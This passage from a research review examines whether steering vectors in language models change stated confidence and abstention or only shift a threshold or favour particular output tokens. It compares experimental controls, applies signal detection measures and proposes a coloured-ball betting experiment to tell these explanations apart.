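α(u₅ − u₂) · v/s

Apart from small differences in s, this change in the log-odds is the same on every question, however sure the model is of its answer. It is therefore the simplest kind of response bias.

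However, a constant shift doesn't prove that the vector worked this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a shift of the same form for a model's belief about a concept. The evidence has to come from the vector's direction.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the output vectors to the activations at each layer and measured how often the correct token ranked first. For 24 two-class concepts in five models, the highest rate across layers predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Probe accuracy did not predict how well steering worked. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect.

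Part of the correlation follows from the design, because Billa measured success by the probability of a single target token. The correlation also includes concepts that scored near zero and that steering hardly affected. Without those concepts, it drops to about 0.5 in two models but stays at 0.84 or above in the other three.

The confidence experiments that ask for a single token are close to Billa's setting. Kumaran and colleagues could multiply their abstention vector by the output vectors for the numbers 1 to 5. If 5 scored well below the others, the vector could reduce abstentions by directly lowering the score for that token. The layer at which steering works best counts somewhat against this explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, factual answers lined up with their output tokens only in the last third of the network, and steering at the middle layer did nothing. But Gemma 3 27B's abstentions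 responded most to steering halfway through the network.

In Miao and Ungar's experiment, it is less clear how the vector changed the ratings. Average ratings rose almost linearly with the vector's strength, but a constant push towards the tokens for high numbers could produce much the same result.

### Reading a concept without writing it

Some vectors detect a concept well but do little to produce it. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) made vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring" by taking the average activation over texts about one concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. Gangloff then took two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and steered them with the vector for a general concept while they wrote about a more specific concept that it includes.

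Subtraction did make the general concept appear less often, but only within a narrow range of strengths. In the smaller model, subtracting a vector 36% as long as a typical activation lowered the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to 0.43 per 100 words, and subtracting one 55% as long lowered it to 0.33. Weaker steering had little effect, and much stronger steering made the text incoherent.

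Gangloff's internal measure feeds the finished text back into the unsteered model and projects the resulting activations onto the concept vector. At 130% steering strength, subtracting the vector should have lowered this measure but instead raised it by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The measures for unrelated concepts rose too, so the text had broken down rather than become more about the concept. Adding and subtracting a vector can therefore have opposite effects at some strengths but not at others.

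The internal measure was also misleading at moderate strengths. On prompts unrelated to the concept, inserting one sentence about it raised the measure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a second model acting as judge chose the edited text as more about the concept 33 percentage points more often than it chose the original. Steering raised the measure by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's margin was at most one percentage point. Checking a confidence vector by projecting the model's later activations onto that same vector could be misleading in the same way.

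The vectors also left out information that the models had. They captured how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other, as "ring" includes "field". Yet a probe could tell whether an object belonged to a structure, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger. The information was lost because of how the vectors were built. When Gangloff instead built vectors from questions about particular objects, read at the object's name, their AUROC was 0.82–0.89, compared with 0.44–0.52 for the original vectors.

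A confidence vector may lose information in a similar way. Kumaran and colleagues balanced the number of examples for each chosen option before averaging. This is a sensible control, but it removes most of what could tie the confidence to a particular answer. At best, the vector carries a general level of confidence.

The weak steering may carry over less well to confidence. Gangloff's emotion vectors pointed towards the emotions' names several times more strongly than the mathematical vectors pointed towards the names of their concepts. Confidence affects the tone of a text, as emotions do, so it may behave more like an emotion than like a mathematical concept such as a ring.

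### Averages that hide the items

Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, examined how steering that raises an average affects individual items. People often take "some pets" to mean "not all pets" but seldom take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho collected 121 such word pairs and steered the activations of four open models towards the implied reading.

Steering every pair with the same strength made the implied reading much more common, but the pairs that had favoured it most before steering no longer favoured it most afterwards (the rank correlation between before and after was −0.02 to 0.05). When Cho steered more strongly on pairs where people draw the inference more readily, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39.

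This is the weakest of the five studies as evidence about steering. Cho supplied the human ordering in the second condition, so the results were bound to reproduce some of it. The loss of order in the first condition could be partly a ceiling effect, since few items favoured the implied reading at first and most then shifted strongly. Cho also altered stored activations and measured which reading they resembled, without generating responses from the models.

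Other work suggests that the problem is real. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from seven kinds of training prompt all had a positive average effect, but the size of the effect varied widely. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) selects ambiguity vectors that act on some examples more than others, because a useful direction should not shift every example equally.

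Differences between questions matter especially for confidence. Adding the same amount to every confidence value leaves the AUROC unchanged. Setting every value to the same higher number can raise the average just as much, but it reduces the AUROC to 0.5 because the values no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

An average rating can't distinguish these cases. In Miao and Ungar's experiment, Mistral's average rating on MATH reached 99.0%, which leaves almost no room for differences between questions. For Gemma's abstentions, the accuracy figures are only weak evidence that steering disturbed the ranking. Comparing each question's confidence before and after steering would test this directly.

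### Can a confidence vector avoid these failures?

None of the five studies steered with a vector built from high- and low-confidence trials. They show that a vector can change a model's answers without carrying the concept it is named for, but they don't show how often this happens. Showing that a particular confidence vector has this problem would require evidence about that vector.

Researchers can also detect these failures by checking whether a vector works by directly promoting output tokens. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors for choosing a tool with vectors of the same length that pointed straight at the tool's first token. The tool vectors worked better across a band of layers, but the token vectors worked better near the output. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), an early-layer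 vector made a model backtrack although it did not point towards words like "Wait". Vectors from later layers did point towards such words but steered less well. These results show that steering does not always work by directly promoting output tokens.

Researchers can also check whether a vector generally pushes the model towards one response. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1 to see whether it would report them. Those vectors might have just made "yes" more likely, so the experiment also added them during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The model didn't say "yes" any more often. A similar test for Gemma would add the abstention vector to questions where option 5 is an ordinary answer.

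The reply is fair, but researchers still have to check for a failure even when it is detectable. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Miao and Ungar report how their vectors project onto the response tokens, and Kumaran and colleagues don't report how their results compare with steering by the natural difference between confident and unconfident trials. Passing these tests also wouldn't show that a vector encodes confidence, because a vector that lowered the model's threshold for answering could be of natural size, point away from every output token and keep the questions in the same order of confidence.

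## The controls compared

Researchers have devised many controls for experiments on monkeys and language models, but no experiment has combined more than a few of them. The table lists the explanation each control can rule out and the closest example of its use.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the intervention with a real change in evidence | An effect unlike that of evidence | Fetsch and colleagues, in monkeys | Current and added motion shifted choices and bets in similar ways |
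| Check whether the effect reverses when the evidence favours the other answer | A lower threshold, or a fixed push against opting out | Fetsch and colleagues | With current, sure bets became rarer for preferred motion and more common for opposite motion |
| Ask for a second report in other words or numbers | A preference for particular words | Kumaran and colleagues, on stated confidence; Cheng and colleagues | Ratings moved in each format |
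| Reassign the response labels | A preference for one letter or number | Gao and colleagues, on moral and social judgements | Steering followed the old letters in one task and the meaning in another |
| Check selectivity | Opting out at random | Fetsch and colleagues; Kumaran and colleagues, on abstention | Monkeys still opted out of unreliable trials; Gemma's accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% |
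| Add a random or shuffled vector of equal size | An effect that any such vector would have | Gupta and colleagues, on giving in to misleading cues | Per unit of confidence, the controls often did as much as the confidence vector |
| Add a vector of equal size that points at the output token | A direct push on that token | *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* | Tool vectors did better over a band of layers and worse near the output |
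| Remove the direction | An effect that exists only when an experimenter adds the vector | Nobody, for a confidence direction | Kumaran and colleagues removed a whole activation, which disrupted ratings |
| Use an intervention of natural size | An effect that needs an abnormally large push | Kumaran and colleagues | Restoring one natural activation recovered 24% of the lost confidence |
| Build the vector from a prompt with no option to abstain | A preference about abstaining that the vector picked up from its own prompt | Kumaran, in Gemma 4 | Subtracting the vector raised abstention, and adding it lowered abstention by less |

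Only the controls in the first two rows give strong evidence that a vector has not changed the threshold, and nobody has applied either to a model's abstentions. The controls researchers have used on models mostly test for damage or for a preference for particular words. A vector that lowered the threshold could pass all of those.

### How much a second report can exclude

Asking for confidence in a new format is a useful control only if the model must express the same confidence with different tokens. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for ratings from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. A vector could therefore raise a model's average rating substantially by making one number it already uses often more likely.

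Unusual rating scales make it easier to tell whether a vector raises confidence or only promotes a particular number. Dai and Wang also used ranges such as 0–73 and 3–38, and found that models still preferred round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, a vector that only promoted the number 95 would produce invalid ratings or have no effect, while one that raised confidence should move ratings towards 38.

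### Removing the direction

Adding a vector shifts the activations for easy and hard questions equally. To remove a direction, a researcher can instead replace each question's position along it with the average position:

h′ = h − (h · v̂ − m)v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average of h · v̂ over many questions. The average stays the same, but the activations no longer differ along that direction. If the direction carries confidence that the model uses, the model's abstentions should then depend less on the evidence.

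The table applies the abstention rule fitted to GPT-4o (a threshold of 0.77 and τ = 0.20) to two questions, one at 40% confidence and one at 90%. The last row assumes that the direction carries 80% of the difference in confidence between them.

| Intervention | P(abstain) at 40% | P(abstain) at 90% | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Add 0.20 to confidence | 0.70 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
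| Remove the direction | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Adding the vector lowers both probabilities and leaves the link with confidence intact. Removing the direction nearly erases the link but changes the average abstention rate only from 0.60 to 0.64, so reporting only the average would miss most of the effect.

Removing a direction that encodes the decision to abstain would also weaken the link, because that decision depends on confidence. It would therefore help to check whether the same removal also makes ratings depend less on the evidence. If it has no effect, that would be only weak evidence against the direction encoding confidence, since other directions or positions may hold the same information. Removing a random direction should have little effect.

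### Vectors from prompts without abstention

Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector from a prompt that offered abstention because researchers usually derive a vector from the context in which they will use it, and the option to abstain changes how Gemma 3 27B ranks the answers. The answer that Gemma ranked first without the option still ranked first among the four real answers on 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those where it abstained.

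A vector from the prompt without the abstention option (option 5) might fail even if it encoded confidence, because the two contexts differ. Success would be more informative than failure, since this vector cannot encode a preference for option 5.

### Brains and models as test objects

Experimenters reward monkeys for good bets. The size of the sure bet's reward determines how confident a monkey should be before it declines the sure bet, so opting out can be interpreted without relying on instructions.

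For a language model, the prompt has to supply that meaning. How often Gemma abstained under a threshold instruction depended heavily on the wording. Stating the stakes sometimes works. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the prompt described one answer as high-risk, all three models shifted their criterion accordingly. But the models Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty for errors rose. Experimenters therefore have to check that a model responds to the stakes before interpreting its bets.

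Rewards also have a drawback, because monkeys learn from them, and they developed a bias against the current's effect. A model with fixed weights starts each run afresh, so it cannot learn to compensate from one question to the next, but its later layers may still cancel part of an intervention within a run.

Under greedy decoding, a model should give the same response each time it receives the same prompt, so an experimenter can run each question with the vector added, subtracted and absent, and attribute any difference to the vector. A monkey's neurons, by contrast, respond differently each time it is shown the same dots.

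A model's ratings can change with the wording of the prompt, even though a run can be replayed exactly. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the same answers under two prompts, one with the confidence instructions at the start and one with them after the answer, and the ratings correlated at only 0.63. Experiments on models therefore need several wordings, for much the same reason that experiments on monkeys need many trials.

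An experimenter can record every activation in a model and subtract a single direction from one of them. In monkeys, researchers could record only a small sample of neurons and only partially suppress a patch of them. Both brains and models have redundancy, so even precise removal may leave the same information elsewhere.

The electrode has one advantage over a steering vector. Before stimulating each site, researchers measured which direction of motion the nearby neurons preferred, and that preference almost always predicted the direction of any significant effect on the monkey's choices. Each site tested the prediction anew, because the preferred direction differed between sites.

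For small interventions, the effect of −v follows from the effect of v, so flipping a vector's sign is not an independent test. Kumaran and colleagues also built their abstention vector partly from the behaviour they wanted to explain. A set of vectors built from different topics and kinds of evidence, with a prediction for each before testing, would be more comparable to using many electrode sites.

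### A moved criterion and changed sensitivity

Signal detection theory can separate how readily a model answers from how well it chooses which questions to answer. Let H be the proportion answered among questions the model would get right, and F the proportion answered among those it would get wrong. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

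criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's abstentions separate right from wrong answers better. A higher c means that it answers less readily.

Calculating H and F for Gemma requires its accuracy on the 500 steered questions when it has to answer them all. Kumaran and colleagues report only its accuracy on the full set of 1,000, which was 55.1%. The table uses that figure and a slightly lower one. Both calculations assume that steering changed which questions Gemma answered but not the answers themselves.

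| Assumed accuracy | c, vector subtracted | c, vector added | d′, vector subtracted | d′, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.1% | 0.44 | −1.53 | 0.15 | −0.42 |
| 52.0% | 0.44 | −1.51 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Under both assumptions, the criterion falls by almost two standard deviations between the strongest subtraction and the strongest addition. Sensitivity falls under one assumption and rises under the other. The published figures therefore show a large change in criterion but give little information about sensitivity. Gemma's answers to those 500 questions when it cannot abstain would help determine how sensitivity changes.

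A shift in the criterion can still come from a real change in confidence. Signal detection measures the criterion relative to the model's confidence in right and wrong answers, so raising every confidence value by the same amount changes H and F the same way lowering the threshold would. A constant d′ therefore fits both explanations.

According to Cacioli, sampling temperature affected sensitivity as well as the criterion because a higher temperature changes the answers a model gives, so the experimenter is no longer comparing confidence in the same set of answers. Steering could also change the answers. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the answer first and then intervening on the decision to submit it.

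Estimates of sensitivity also depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Cacioli first reported that Mistral 7B separated its right and wrong answers better than Llama 3 8B Instruct, with sensitivities of 1.97 and 1.39. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the data with different confidence bins and corrected scoring, and the order reversed, with 1.12 for Mistral and 1.35 for Llama. The original scorer often marked a right answer wrong when it was part of a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

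Cacioli also argues that researchers should not use meta-d′ for open-ended questions, because it requires a choice between two alternatives. If researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ no longer measures how well the model judges its answers.

Dai and Wang use a calculation of this kind to conclude that models give better confidence judgements on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. That conclusion is less secure than their counts of how often models repeat the same few numbers.

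As an alternative, Cacioli divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. This measure ranked four models in the same order as the accuracy each could gain by abstaining when its confidence was low. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not strong. Using questions with two possible answers avoids both the scoring problem and the dispute over meta-d′.

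### What an intervention can establish

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models into three levels. An associational claim is that an activation predicts a behaviour, and an interventional claim is that changing the activation changes the behaviour on average. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular input if the activation had been different.

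Steering provides interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues call a vector that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle". They argue that calling it the model's representation of a concept requires further evidence, such as evidence that it works in other settings, affects only the intended concept and combines properly with the rest of the model's computation. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

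They apply the same caution to activation patching. To show that a restored activation was necessary on a given input, and not just sufficient, a researcher has to show that the output would have differed without it.

Exact replay lets a researcher easily rerun the same prompt with the direction removed and see whether the model still abstains. Deciding what counts as removing the direction is harder, because the result depends on what replaces the removed activation and what else stays fixed.

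However, moving to a higher level would not distinguish confidence from a threshold. If raising confidence and lowering the threshold have the same effect on every question in an experiment, they also have the same effect on any single question. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. Separating these two explanations requires a task in which higher confidence and a lower threshold lead to different behaviour.

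### A proposed experiment

The following design is a new proposal that nobody has run. It adapts the monkeys' betting task for a language model whose activations the experimenter can change.

The model reads that one box holds 60% red balls and 40% blue, and another holds 40% red and 60% blue. Someone has picked a box at random and drawn balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw. The prompt lists the colours drawn, and the model has to judge which box they came from. The lead of one colour over the other determines the evidence:

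log-odds(mostly red box) = (red balls − blue balls) × ln(0.6/0.4)

Each ball raises or lowers the log odds by 0.405. A lead of two balls makes the likelier box 69% likely, and a lead of three makes it 77% likely. Like the coherence of moving dots, the lead measures which answer the evidence favors and by how much, in a fixed unit. Trivia questions have no such measure.

The experimenter intervenes at the line break after the draws. What follows the line break varies between runs, so the activation there cannot depend on which of these measurements comes next:

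- The model names the likelier box.
- It submits its choice or passes. A right choice earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 7, and passing earns nothing, so it should submit when it is more than 70% confident. The letters for "submit" and "pass" vary at random.
- It states the chance that its choice is right, on a scale from 0 to 20 in some runs and from 3 to 38 in others.
- It submits or passes with the payoffs reversed. A wrong choice now earns 7 points and a right one loses 3, so it should submit when it is less than 70% confident.
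- It reads further draws of the colour that was behind, one at a time, until it changes its mind about the box.

The candidate confidence vector is the average activation for large leads minus the average for small ones, with red and blue ahead equally often. The activations come from a prompt where the model only has to name the more likely box, with no mention of passing. Three other vectors from the same model serve as comparisons for the rival explanations. An evidence vector contrasts red leads with blue leads, a threshold vector contrasts lenient payoffs with strict ones, and a token vector points from the letter for "pass" towards the letter for "submit".

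The remaining controls are random and shuffled vectors. All the vectors have the same length, which matches the average difference between activations for leads of two and three. If the confidence vector works only at a much greater length, that is evidence against the claim that it encodes confidence.

Changing the prompt gives another comparison. Adding a red ball changes the evidence, and altering the payoffs changes the threshold. Describing the boxes as 70% and 30% instead of 60% and 40% raises confidence without changing which box is more likely.

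Before steering, the experimenter has to confirm that the model passes more often when the lead is small and that it follows both sets of payoffs. The model may recount the balls at later tokens instead of using the activations at the line break. Swapping natural activations at the line break between prompts would show whether they matter, and blocking later tokens from attending to the draws would force the model to rely on them.

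### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for a lead of two balls. The result before the slash is for when red is ahead, and the result after it is for when blue is ahead. The predictions assume the abstention rule used above, with a threshold of 0.70 and τ = 0.10. Each intervention is just strong enough to lower passing from 0.52 to 0.33 when red is ahead.

| Effect of the vector | Choice of box | Passes | Stated chance of being right | Submits, payoffs reversed | Opposing balls needed to change its mind |
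|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 3 / 3 |
| Adds evidence worth one red ball | More often red | 0.33 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.73 | 4 / 2 |
| Raises confidence by 0.08 | Unchanged | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 4 / 4 or 3 / 3 |
| Makes the model readier to submit | Unchanged | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 3 / 3 |
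| Pushes the response away from "pass" | Unchanged | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 3 / 3 |

All four interventions look the same when red is ahead and the payoffs are ordinary. When blue is ahead, added evidence can be distinguished from the other interventions because it makes the model less confident. Reversing the payoffs distinguishes higher confidence from a greater readiness to submit, because a more confident model should then submit less often.

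The last column tests confidence without a rating or a threshold for passing. A model that has become more confident in what the first draws showed should need more opposing balls before it switches boxes. The table gives two possibilities for raised confidence because the model might have a separate confidence signal that affects its ratings and bets but not its choice of box. Needing more opposing balls would therefore be good evidence that confidence changed, but needing the same number would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

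The experimenter should estimate the size of each effect from only the passing rates under the ordinary payoffs, then predict the other columns before looking at them. This follows the test in which Fetsch and colleagues used monkeys' bets to predict the animals' choices of direction.

The confidence vector's direction can also be removed by holding every prompt at the average position along it. If the model uses this direction to carry confidence, removing it should make both passing and ratings depend less on the lead. Both should depend on the lead about as much as before if the direction carries only a general readiness to submit.

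Working out the odds from coloured balls may differ from being unsure of a remembered fact. The experimenter should therefore add the same vector while the model answers two-option factual questions, and repeat the ratings and both kinds of bet. A vector that worked only with the balls might encode the size of one colour's lead over the other instead of confidence in general.

### Explanations that remain hard to separate

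In the table, a lower threshold for submitting and a push away from "pass" lead to the same predictions. Changing which letter means "submit" would reveal a push tied to one letter. But a push towards whichever letter means "submit" is hard to distinguish from a lower threshold, and the distinction may not matter for many purposes.

Raised confidence is also hard to distinguish from a shift in the threshold to which the model compares its confidence. Under the reversed payoffs, a vector that made the model readier to submit would raise the threshold, which is the highest confidence at which it submits. Another vector might instead lower the threshold under both sets of payoffs and lower the boundaries between ratings by the same amount. Its effects on bets and ratings would be identical to those of higher confidence. Only the opposing balls might distinguish the two, and only if the model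 used its confidence when combining old and new draws.

Placing the payoffs after the line break helps a little, because at that point the model has not yet used them to set a threshold that the vector could shift. The edited activation could still affect how the model sets the threshold later.

A vector might also raise confidence by amplifying the evidence, so that every lead counts for more. The table would then show raised confidence and 4 / 4 in the last column. The log-odds of the two boxes would help distinguish amplification from a separate confidence signal. Amplification should make them more extreme in the first choice, before any opposing balls appear, whereas a separate signal should leave them unchanged.
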